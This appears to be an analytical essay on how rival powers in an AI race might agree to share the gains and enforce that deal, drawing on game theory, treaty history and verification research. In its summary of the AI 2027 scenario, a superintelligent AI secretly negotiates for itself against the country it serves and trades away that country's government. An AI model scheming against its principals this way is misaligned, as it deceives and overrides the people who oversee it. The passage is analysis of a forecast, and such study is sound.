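Both sides in an AI race have plenty of evidence to wait for, because every new model or revised ranking could prove either of them right. Suppose the two powers could split the resources evenly today, but each believes there is an 80% chance that events will soon force the other to accept the smaller share of Nash's 78–22 split. If value is logarithmic in resources, each considers waiting as good as receiving about 6,060 units for certain. Both therefore refuse the 5,000 units an even split would give them, although at least one is making a serious mistake.

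A deadline can encourage agreement, but often only at the last moment. According to *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011), optimistic parties with a nearby deadline delay agreement until the last period before it. An AI race also has a deadline, the moment when one side gains a decisive strategic advantage, but nobody knows in advance when it will come, so parties who plan to sign just before it could easily miss it.

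The rivals could share information to bring their estimates of the odds closer together. That would help if both learned that the race was close. If they learned that one of them was almost certain to win, they would no longer be overconfident, but they would also lose most of the insurance that an agreement to share could give them.

### Contracts that bet on the winner

Optimists can instead use their disagreement. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what an AI system should do if it acts for several parties with different beliefs. They hope that if a powerful system takes those beliefs into account, states will be more willing to share it and less likely to race to build their own.

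In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it, so both have concave utility. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives all the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, even though it will leave one of them with no cake.

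Critch and Russell prove a general rule for agreements that nobody can improve for one party without hurting another. Each party starts with some weight. After each observation, the system multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the observation. It then chooses whatever maximizes the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If they had held the same beliefs, their relative weights would never have changed.

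In the two-power example, the parties would be betting on who wins the race. Suppose each gives itself an 80% chance and they start with equal weights. With logarithmic value, the best contract lets the winner keep 80% of the resources, and each side values this contract at about 6,060 units. Each hoped to gain almost exactly that much by waiting to persuade the other, so the contract removes the reason for delay.

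| Value of resources | Winner keeps | Loser gets | Each thinks the contract is worth | Each thinks the race is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 80% | 2,000 units | about 6,060 units | about 1,590 units |
| Square root | 94% | about 590 units | about 6,800 units | about 6,430 units |
| Linear | 100% | nothing | about 8,000 units | about 8,000 units |

In the square-root case, if each side is 80% confident of winning, the powers can't agree on fixed shares, because each would need more than 6,400 of the 10,000 units. They can still agree on a contract that gives the winner 94%. Overconfidence alone therefore need not prevent a deal between rivals with concave value, but the deal can provide very little insurance against losing.

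The shape of the value curve determines how much of the original gamble returns. With logarithmic value, the winner's utility exceeds the loser's by only 0.6 under the contract, compared with 4 in the race. With square-root value, nearly three quarters of the race's utility difference remains. With linear value, the contract is equivalent to the race.

The bet also creates a danger that the cake does not, because a government can try to win the race, whereas Alice can't change the cake's colour. The more the contract rewards the winner, the more reason both sides have to hurry and take risks. A safer contract could lower the stakes, for instance by letting the winner keep 60%. With logarithmic value, each overconfident government would still value this contract at about 5,530 units, more than an even split.

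Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's true beliefs and still disagree. Governments would have trouble meeting this condition, since each could gain by exaggerating its confidence. Critch and Russell also warn that such a contract works only if the parties still uphold it after events have settled the bet.

### A bargain struck late

The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes what may happen if rivals delay making a deal. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, slows down to make its AI safer and loses its lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By December 2027 their systems are about equally capable, although OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. China fears that the United States will soon be too far ahead to catch and wants both countries to slow down.

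This would be a good moment to sign. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, and both countries have been working on ways to verify an agreement. But neither government wants to be seen giving in, neither fully trusts the inspections, and the talks produce nothing. Two months later an American AI advises the president that he could make a deal or race for complete victory. He chooses to race, expecting he can still make a deal if war threatens.

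The deal in *AI 2027* comes in July 2028, when AI systems far more intelligent than people advise both governments. DeepCent's system does not care about China and secretly negotiates for itself, so China's people have no say in the terms. Because the American side is stronger, the American system gets the rights to most of the resources in space and the Chinese system gets the rest. A note compares the method of division to a game-theoretic calculation. The Chinese system also agrees to let the Americans replace the government in Beijing if they wish, in exchange for a few percent more of the resources.

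Kokotajlo and colleagues present this ending as a forecast, not a recommendation. Its details are guesses, so it can't show that real talks would fail the same way. In 2026 the team published a scenario it would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious work.

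Late in the race, the stronger side has little left to insure against, so it has a selfish reason to offer something only if the weaker side can still do damage. Suppose the leader in the two-power example is certain to win, but a final conflict would destroy 1,000 of its 10,000 units and leave the loser with 1. The leader would give up at most 1,000 units to avoid the fight, and Nash's solution would give the weaker side only about 170. The weaker side could have had 5,000 if it had signed when the odds were even. It could also lose the 170 as soon as the leader found a way to win without a destructive fight.

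## Why the winner would have reason to break the agreement

Signing early would get the weaker side much better terms than signing late, but the winner would still have to honor them. In the two-power example, each power promises to share because it might lose and need the other's help. The winner has to keep that promise only after it has won, when it needs nothing from the loser. With logarithmic value, a winner that keeps its word has 5,000 units and a utility of 3.7, while a winner that breaks it has 10,000 units and a utility of 4.

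An insurer is similarly tempted to break its agreement whenever a house it insures burns down. It pays because a court would otherwise make it pay, and because it wants to sell more policies next year. No court could force a state with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its agreement, and Forethought accepts that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter such a state either.

### Bargains that fail because power will shift

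Both sides may want a deal now even though one of them will later gain by breaking it. This is a *commitment problem*, which Fearon considers one of two main reasons why rational states go to war. (The other is that they hide their strength and resolve from each other.) In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often do without a sheriff because they can punish a cheat next time, but a gunslinger who is shot dead can't punish his killer.

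A commitment problem can also cause a war before either side has broken a promise. Suppose the United States and China are evenly matched today, but both know that the United States would certainly win any war from next year. A war at any time would destroy 2,000 of the 10,000 units, and both sides value resources linearly. If China attacks now, it has an even chance of winning the remaining 8,000 units, which is worth 4,000 on average. If it waits, it can keep at most 2,000, because the United States could get 8,000 by fighting.

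The United States and China would both prefer 5,000 units each to a war today. But next year the United States will be able to take at least 8,000, so China has no reason to believe an American promise to take only 5,000, and it attacks.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of war. If states are very patient and value resources linearly, the declining state prefers to fight when

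(rise in the rival's chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

where d is the fraction of resources that a war destroys. In the example, the American chance of winning rises from 50% to 100% and d is 20%, so the left side is 40%. If a war destroyed more than a third of the resources, China would do better to wait.

Powell finds that the shift in power has to be large and fast. If power shifts slowly, the sides can adjust their terms as they go. AI that speeds up its own development could shift power very fast, and it could make the later war less destructive. If the United States could defeat China next year without destroying anything, China would be left with 1 unit. China would then prefer to fight today, even if the war destroyed 90% of all resources. With logarithmic value, an even chance of ending up with 1,000 units or 1 unit is worth about as much as 32 units for certain. This assumes that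 the victor could enjoy what was left, which might not be true after a nuclear war.

Fearon's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia's ambitions in the Balkans threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push further, so Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that Germany's fear alone caused the war, though it made Germany more willing to risk one.

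Good intentions don't solve the problem. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Motives can also change. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that new leaders may take office and that power may change the leaders who hold it. China might therefore believe the current American government but doubt the one that eventually wins the race.

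*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. Nobody could hold a country with that advantage to its treaties. Patell and Guest are less sure that such an advantage is possible, because the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. They add that rivals will also be uncertain about what AI can do and how the United States would use it. A promise may therefore prevent a war even if rivals don't fully believe it, as long as it makes waiting look somewhat safer than attacking.

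Two powers that stay evenly matched might still break an agreement if guarding it costs too much. Suppose each receives 5,000 units a year and has to spend 1,500 of them on deterring the other, leaving 3,500. If a war would permanently reduce the total to 8,000 a year but free the victor from any need to arm, an even chance of winning is worth 4,000 a year on average. If each power values every additional unit equally, both would rather fight. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war.

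### Insurance without a court

People do sometimes insure each other without courts. Villagers help a neighbour whose harvest has failed, and relatives support each other through hard times. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, asks when such arrangements last. In his model, luck divides a fixed income between two people in each period, and whoever gets more can give some to the other. If either refuses to pay what they agreed, all sharing stops from then on. The lucky person therefore pays only if

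utility of sharing now + value of a future with sharing ≥ utility of keeping everything now + value of a future without sharing

In one of his examples, a coin toss gives one person the whole income in each period, and utility is the square root of income. Equal sharing gives each person a utility of 0.71 in every period. A lucky person who refuses to share gets 1 now and 0.5 on average in each later period. If both people value each period half as much as the one before, sharing is worth 1.41 in total and refusing is worth 1.5, so the arrangement collapses. If they are more patient and value each period 60% as much, sharing is worth 1.77 and refusing 1.75, so it survives.

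Less patient people may still share a little, but Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, finds that the best arrangement they can sustain never insures them fully. According to the 1993 draft, full sharing is also easier to sustain when people are more risk averse, which is encouraging for rivals who fear losing.

But a self-interested winner has a reason to share only while it thinks its lead might be temporary. The rich share in Kocherlakota's model because they are sure to be poor again, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove that prospect. If the winner of the first coin toss also won every later one, keeping everything would give it a utility of 1 in every period, compared with 0.71 from sharing. However patient it was, it would not give up even a tenth, because that would lower its utility to 0.95 in every period.

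### How much trust an agreement needs

A rival does not have to be certain that the agreement will hold. Suppose a government stops racing when it signs, so that if the other side cheats, it ends up with 1 unit. Let t be its estimate of the probability that the agreement will hold. With the logarithmic utilities from before (3.70 for half of the resources, 0 for 1 unit and 2 for a race at even odds), signing is better if

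t × 3.70 > 2, or t > 54%

A government with an 80% chance of winning the race expects a utility of 3.2 from it, so it needs to be about 86.5% confident that the agreement will be kept before joining. Its weaker rival needs to be only 22% confident because it gives up less by leaving the race.

The threshold falls if cheating does less damage. The general rule is

t > (utility of racing − utility if the deal fails) / (utility of the deal − utility if the deal fails)

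Suppose cheating delays the victim without putting it out of the race, so that its chance of winning falls from 50% to 30%. Failure then has a utility of 1.2, and the government needs to be only 32% confident that the agreement will hold. If a failed deal returns both sides to the race at the same odds, the numerator is zero, and any chance of success makes the agreement worth signing. This is why a treaty with a 50% chance of holding could still be attractive in the earlier calculation about waiting.

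| Chance of winning the race | Confidence needed if failure leaves 1 unit | If failure lowers the chance of winning by 20 points | If failure returns both to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 22% | any |
| 50% | 54% | 32% | any |
| 80% | 86.5% | 62% | any |

These figures are for an even split and logarithmic value. With square-root value, a government with even odds that would be left with 1 unit needs to be 71% confident. With linear value, no level of confidence is enough.

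The two powers could also keep racing at full speed after signing, which would leave only the danger that the winner refuses to share. A government that means to keep its own promise then needs little trust in its rival. Giving away half after a win lowers its utility by 0.3, while receiving half after a loss raises it by 3.7. At even odds of winning, the agreement is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 8% likely to share. This threshold rises to 33% for a government with an 80% chance of winning, and to 42% at even odds if utility grows with the square root of the share held.

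A government that plans to break its promise loses nothing by signing such an agreement, so a signature is little evidence of a government's intentions. Patell and Guest find that gestures requiring sacrifice are also weak evidence. An aggressive government would sacrifice a lot to look peaceful until it had won, because it would gain more than a peaceful one from not being attacked in the meantime.

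### What might restrain a winner anyway

Domestic law is weak protection for a foreign rival, even though a winning government might still have to obey its own courts and legislature. The US Congress can override a treaty at home by passing a later law, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so they are even less likely to make the leadership hand over half of its winnings. Domestic law is more useful for holding a company to the agreement, at least until the company becomes stronger than the state.

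Reputation normally matters because governments need to make other deals. Patell and Guest doubt that it would restrain a state with a decisive advantage, which might no longer care whether others wanted to deal with it. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if breaking it benefited them. Patell and Guest think leaders might prefer to be admired rather than feared, but they don't expect this to be enough.

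A winner might also share because it cares about people in the losing country, and sharing a little would cost it almost nothing. Suppose the winner values its own resources logarithmically and gives the loser's utility a weight of w compared with its own. It then chooses the loser's share, s, to maximise

log(1 − s) + w × log(s)

If the winner cares about the loser w times as much as about itself, the best share for it to give away is w / (1 + w). A winner that cared one ninety-ninth as much about the loser would freely give away 1% of everything, which is 100 units, or ten times what the loser has today. It would give away 10% if it cared one ninth as much, and half if it cared equally about both. Mild goodwill could therefore save the loser from ruin, but it would not lead to an even split.

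If rivals expect this kind of generosity, they also have less need for an agreement, because losing would be less of a disaster.

Some leaders would keep a promise simply because they had made it. A winner with logarithmic value would give up fairly little by doing so, but one with linear value would give up much more. An altruistic winner who distrusted the rival's values could even break the agreement out of moral conviction.

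A smaller promise is easier to keep because the winner gains less by breaking it. Promising a tenth instead of half reduces that gain from 0.30 to about 0.05 in utility. At even odds, a tenth still provides 87% of the benefit of an even split, as the earlier calculation of a cap showed. Rivals who can't enforce an agreement may therefore do better to promise each other less, though the loser would then depend more on the winner's goodwill.

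### Three agreements made before the gains were known

No agreement in history has had to restrain a state that could defeat all others with little loss to itself. But several governments have agreed to divide or share resources before they knew what those resources were worth, and their experience shows how well states keep such promises when they have less reason to break them.

#### The Treaty of Tordesillas

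In 1494, a year after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Castile and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe that their sailors might find. They knew almost nothing about what was there. The *Treaty of Tordesillas*, as reproduced on the website Teaching Legal History, set a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and gave Castile whatever lay to the west and Portugal whatever lay to the east. If one side's ships found land in the other's half, that side had to surrender it immediately, according to the translation published by the Habele Institute. The two crowns also promised to send ships within ten months to fix the position of the line.

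That expedition never sailed, and according to World History Encyclopedia, cartographers at the time could not measure longitude anyway. The bargaining positions were fairly balanced because Spain had the potential riches of the Americas and Portugal had the stronger navy.

For decades the division mostly held. Portugal gained the coast of Brazil, and Spain gained the silver of Mexico and Peru. When both reached the Spice Islands in what is now Indonesia, neither could prove whose half the islands were in, and in 1529 Portugal paid Spain to give up its claim. That agreement drew a line that put the Philippines on Portugal's side, but Spain colonised them anyway and held out against a Portuguese blockade in 1568. Settlers from Brazil also moved far west of the original line. In 1750 the two crowns abandoned the old lines. Spain accepted Brazil's expansion, and Portugal recognised Spain's claim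 to the Philippines.

By then, the territory each side held mattered more than its promises in 1494. But both sides had gained by crossing the line, and neither could take everything. An AI race might not produce a similar balance.

The treaty also did not bind other countries. King Francis I of France demanded to see the clause in "Adam's will" that excluded him, according to Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*. The people who already lived in these lands had no say in the treaty.

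#### The Antarctic Treaty

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, without knowing what the continent's resources were worth. Seven of them claimed parts of it, and some claims overlapped. The signatories promised to use the continent only for peaceful purposes, to make no new claims while the treaty was in force, and to let each other's observers inspect any station. They did not settle who owned what, and they left mining out of the treaty.

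In the 1970s and 1980s, governments became more interested in Antarctic minerals. In 1988 the treaty members adopted a convention to regulate mining, but Australia and France then refused to sign it. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. From 2048, any member with voting rights can ask for a conference to review the ban.

The Antarctic treaty is the most successful of the three agreements, but it has required the least of its members. They promised not to do certain things, which is easier than handing over something valuable, and mining in Antarctica would probably have lost money anyway. The treaty's record suggests that rivals can leave distant resources alone for decades when nobody has much to gain from taking them. A winner that could easily settle other star systems would be much more tempted to break its promise.

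#### The deep seabed

The rules for mining the deep seabed come closest to an advance agreement to share gains. In the 1960s and 1970s, many people expected the metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor to become extremely valuable, but nobody knew when, or which countries would profit. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the "common heritage of mankind". The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an international authority to license mining and share the benefits.

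The convention included a way to divide sites whose value was uncertain. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated value. The authority would then choose one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining. Because the company did not know which part it would keep, it had reason to divide the area fairly.

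Industrial countries liked other terms less, including limits on production and a duty to make mining technology available to others. The United States, whose companies were among those most likely to profit, refused to sign. In 1994 governments dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and gave the largest economies more influence over the authority. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate did not approve the convention. In April 2025, with demand for nickel and cobalt rising, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law.

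The United States had never agreed to the convention, so staying out did not break any promise. The Reagan administration also objected to it on free-market grounds, so expected profits were not the only reason for staying out. Still, the countries best placed to mine had a fair idea of their advantage before any mining began, and they used it to refuse the original terms or get better ones. In an AI race, a clear favourite could do the same before signing, and if it won, it would have another chance to change the terms.

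## How an agreement might be enforced

A winner that could defeat everyone else would share only if it chose to, so enforcement has to begin before anyone has won. The two powers could try to stop either side from gaining such a lead, or they could arrange for someone other than the winner to control whether sharing happens. Forethought discusses methods of both kinds, which the powers could combine.

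### Growing in step

In the simplest arrangement, both powers agree to grow at the same rate. Each watches the other, and if one builds more than its allowance of data centres or weapons, the other retaliates on a similar scale. Each takes its share as new resources become available, so neither has to hand over half of everything at once.

Forethought gives three conditions for the threat of retaliation to enforce an agreement. Each side must be able to see what the other has. No single breach can be decisive, because a power that has already lost can't retaliate. And both sides must care enough about future cooperation to pass up a quick gain.

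Patience sustains cooperation here for the same reason as in Kocherlakota's model of mutual insurance. But if a breach is decisive, a government that cares more about the future has more reason to cheat, because the gain from cheating would last.

The United States and the Soviet Union met these conditions fairly well when they signed the START treaty in 1991. Each reduced its deployed nuclear warheads to about 6,000, and each could check the other with satellites and on-site inspections. A small breach would have achieved little because, as Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution*, a country that can already largely destroy its enemy gains little from being able to do so twice. They think an AI race is more like the race to invent the bomb, in which almost having a weapon is worth little and most of the advantage comes from the last step.

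The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with decisive breaches more directly by restricting defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could attack without expecting a devastating reply. Forethought suggests that AI rivals could similarly each leave their own most advanced systems open to being disabled by the other.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers can already disable each other's AI projects, and that if one state tries to gain a monopoly on power through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

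The rivals would begin with spying and then secretly degrade the AI's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If that failed, they could openly attack cooling systems and power plants with cyberweapons. As a last resort, they could bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state could do little to protect its data centres. Those above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states reach an understanding not to fortify their data centres, similar to the ABM Treaty. They also recommend that states build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks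 a facility that only serves ordinary customers.

Sabotage could keep a rival from winning but would not divide the gains from AI, so it could support a sharing agreement only as the penalty for a large breach. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence through the threat of sabotage would slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

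Leaders may also be unwilling to carry out such a threat. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises this problem but suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the same restraint on others. That is plausible for sanctions or cyberattacks, but much less convincing for bombing a nuclear-armed rival, which could do the attacking country far more harm than slower AI progress would.

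### What inspectors could see

Inspectors learn less from counting a country's AI chips than from counting its missiles, because the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous new model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also rerun a declared computation to confirm that it happened as stated. The aim is to make cheating very slow, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

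*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its chips. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. States could start using human sources with little preparation, but nobody knows how well this would work against a determined government. Until researchers make substantial progress on the hardware, a country that wanted to cheat could probably get around it.

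Inspectors also have to find data centres that nobody declared. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one analysis has shown that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The smallest detectable size is unknown. The paper also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and how they should respond to a violation.

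These proposals cover only computing. To keep two economies growing in step, inspectors would also have to track factories, weapons and eventually equipment in space.

### How long a verified pause could last

Detecting a breach helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Although this agreement is a pause rather than a division of resources, powers that agreed to grow in step would also need time to respond to cheating. Gan chose the model's numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

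The follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work. If the follower secretly continues while the leader pauses, it slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn. Suppose the gap is 100 points. Each month, the follower closes 3.4 points through its own research and 13.2% of the remaining gap through learning. At its initial speed of 16.6 points a month, it would catch up in six months, but with the slowdown it needs 12. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own research.

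During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that this doubles each country's research capacity every year. A follower that waits before cheating can therefore do research faster and catch up sooner, even though it starts no closer to the leader's level. After two years, the leader has less than half as much time to respond as it had at the start.

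Next, Gan asks when cheating would be worthwhile. In the main example, the pause has a value of 2.5 for each country before monitoring costs, and a race has a value of 1. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2. If its rival discovers the cheating in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both receive 1. With P as the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay if

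P × 1 + (1 − P) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so P must be at least 32%. At that level, about two thirds of attempts to cheat would still succeed. Countries would comply only because they would lose more from a failed attempt than they would gain from a successful one. A government that believed one successful breach could cost it everything would probably want much better odds.

As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors need to work harder to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, this limit allows inspections that would discover a continuing violation an average of 5.6 times per 100 months.

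| Month of the pause in which cheating begins | Months until the follower catches up | Discoveries needed per 100 months | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7 | No |

The countries could still deter cheating after month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months, but the inspections would then cost more than the pause was worth to them.

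Better terms can extend the pause. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so cooperation can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. The countries plan to end the pause after 36 months, so after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin. If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a breach, the limit in the main example falls to month 14.8. All these limits are well short of the five-year pause in the Plan A scenario, which Gan set out to test.

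The dates also depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be. A race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe in Gan's main example, but the risk is 80% in Gan's simulation. With a risk that high, the leader would rather stay paused than race, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only once safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a scenario where racing carries a 28% risk, the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

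Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the paused leader. But in the simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first if it restarts on schedule, so cheating would be decisive only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead. Even when a pause is possible, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

### Why evenly matched rivals are harder to police

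A follower with as much computing power as the leader depends less on learning from the leader. If the follower is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's main example, that much monitoring is too expensive for a pause to begin.

If the countries are also equally capable, whichever one cheats moves ahead at once. Whether they can still cooperate depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no affordable amount of monitoring can sustain cooperation. If a decisive lead requires 12 months of such progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

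This complicates an agreement to share the future, because the total gain from sharing is largest when the rivals have even odds of winning. Evenly matched rivals therefore have the most need for insurance against losing, but they may also have the least time to detect cheating.

But risk aversion also makes cheating less tempting. In the two-power example, half of the resources have a utility of 3.70, all of them 4, and an evenly matched race 2. If a discovered breach returns both powers to the race, cheating does not pay when the chance of discovery in time is at least

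(4 − 3.70) / (4 − 2) = 15%

The chance of discovery has to be about 59% if value grows with the square root of a party's share. If value is proportional to the share, discovery would have to be certain, because an even split is then worth no more than the race.

Suppose the United States is an 80% favourite and the powers use Nash's 78–22 split. China then has more to gain by cheating than it would at even odds, and needs to face a 21% chance of discovery to be deterred. But even odds leave less time to catch cheating. If evenly matched rivals have 4.4 months to respond and unequal ones have 12, the evenly matched pair needs about 1.9 times as much monitoring. It also has a larger surplus to draw on, 9,800 units instead of 8,410. Even odds are still better overall as long as monitoring the unequal pair would use less than about 1,500 units, or 15% of the total.

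This comparison is rough because Gan does not match response times to odds of winning. Still, the comparison suggests that cheap monitoring is worth developing while the race is close, when the insurance is most valuable and the time to respond may be shortest.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

Stafford and Trager examine a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stops trying to overtake it. In their model, two states do research and sometimes make discoveries. One discovery will produce transformative AI, but nobody knows which. The state that makes it first receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

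Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both race from then on. The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken, and both face fewer accidents.

The leader keeps sharing because the follower stays close enough to rejoin the race. Regular cash payments can fail because they let the gap grow. Once the follower is too far behind to be a threat, the leader has no reason to pay. The follower can foresee this and will start racing before then, so the leader may never begin paying. A single large payment doesn't help either, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Cash can still work, for instance when discoveries are rare and the gap grows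 slowly.

When the prize for winning is large and smaller discoveries are moderately valuable, the two states will agree to a bargain only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both accept if the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer thinks the follower's cooperation is worth what it would have to give in return. If smaller discoveries are worth very little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain.

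The bargain can sometimes hold without reliable inspections. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret. If transformative AI is probably far away, or accidents are likely or severe, secret research may not be worth the expense and risk. In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at regular intervals. This can also sustain the bargain for some parameter values, but if the leader has nothing new to share, the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating. A leader could also share inferior models while keeping better ones secret, which is why Lawfare prefers a joint laboratory to a promise to share.

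Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft only restricted the spread of weapons. Other countries, some of them close to being able to build a bomb, insisted on provisions for sharing civilian technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also helped keep that number low. Some studies find that civilian nuclear help made recipients more likely to seek a bomb.

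The bargain helps much less with dividing the winnings. The leader does not share its last discovery, so it gets transformative AI first and the follower bears the loss. The threat to resume racing can keep the leader to the bargain until then, but it gives the leader no reason to share the winnings afterwards.

### Short agreements renewed in stages

Forethought also suggests a series of limited agreements. The first might cover only the resources the powers are likely to use within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Each side would have less to gain from a breach, and both could learn whether their inspections work before committing more.

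If a series of agreements has a known end, cooperation can fail from the first stage. In the last stage, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both expect cheating. That removes the reason to comply in the stage before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage. The powers could avoid this by leaving the number of renewals open, but they would still have a reason to race for a stronger position at the next negotiation.

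Even a limited deal can provide a lot of insurance, but only if the winner can't take back what the loser has already received. Suppose the first agreement divides 1,000 of the 10,000 units evenly, and one side later becomes dominant and takes the other 9,000. The winner ends up with 9,500 units and the loser with 500. If each side is equally likely to win and utility is logarithmic, the average utility is 3.34, and the deal provides 79% of the gain from dividing everything evenly.

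The powers could keep the agreement's existing terms in force until both accept new ones, but this works only while the stronger power can't ignore the agreement.

### AI systems that hold their makers to the terms

A winner would find it harder to break its promise if the AI systems carrying out its orders refused to help. Forethought considers AI systems that would automatically retaliate if the other side broke the agreement, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union built a crude version, known as Dead Hand, to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack had killed its leaders. AI could make the penalty more proportionate to the breach.

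A government could also install a system that would damage its own economy or armed forces if it broke the agreement. In the two-power example, the winner would gain another 5,000 units by breaking the promise, so the system would have to be able to destroy at least half of the winner's resources. A false alarm could be ruinous, and a system with a 1% chance of one each year would have about a 40% chance of at least one in 50 years.

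*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a less drastic design, an AI agent that obeys its government unless an order would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would identify the relevant clauses, compare plausible readings of them, consult any rulings by an arbitration body and estimate the risk that its action would breach the treaty. If the risk was too high, it would refuse. A winner that relied on such agents to run its factories, treasury and armed forces would have trouble withholding the loser's share.

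Ordinary obedient AI could make promises less reliable than they are now. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press about them. A government whose AI agents did neither could break a treaty with less risk of resistance or exposure.

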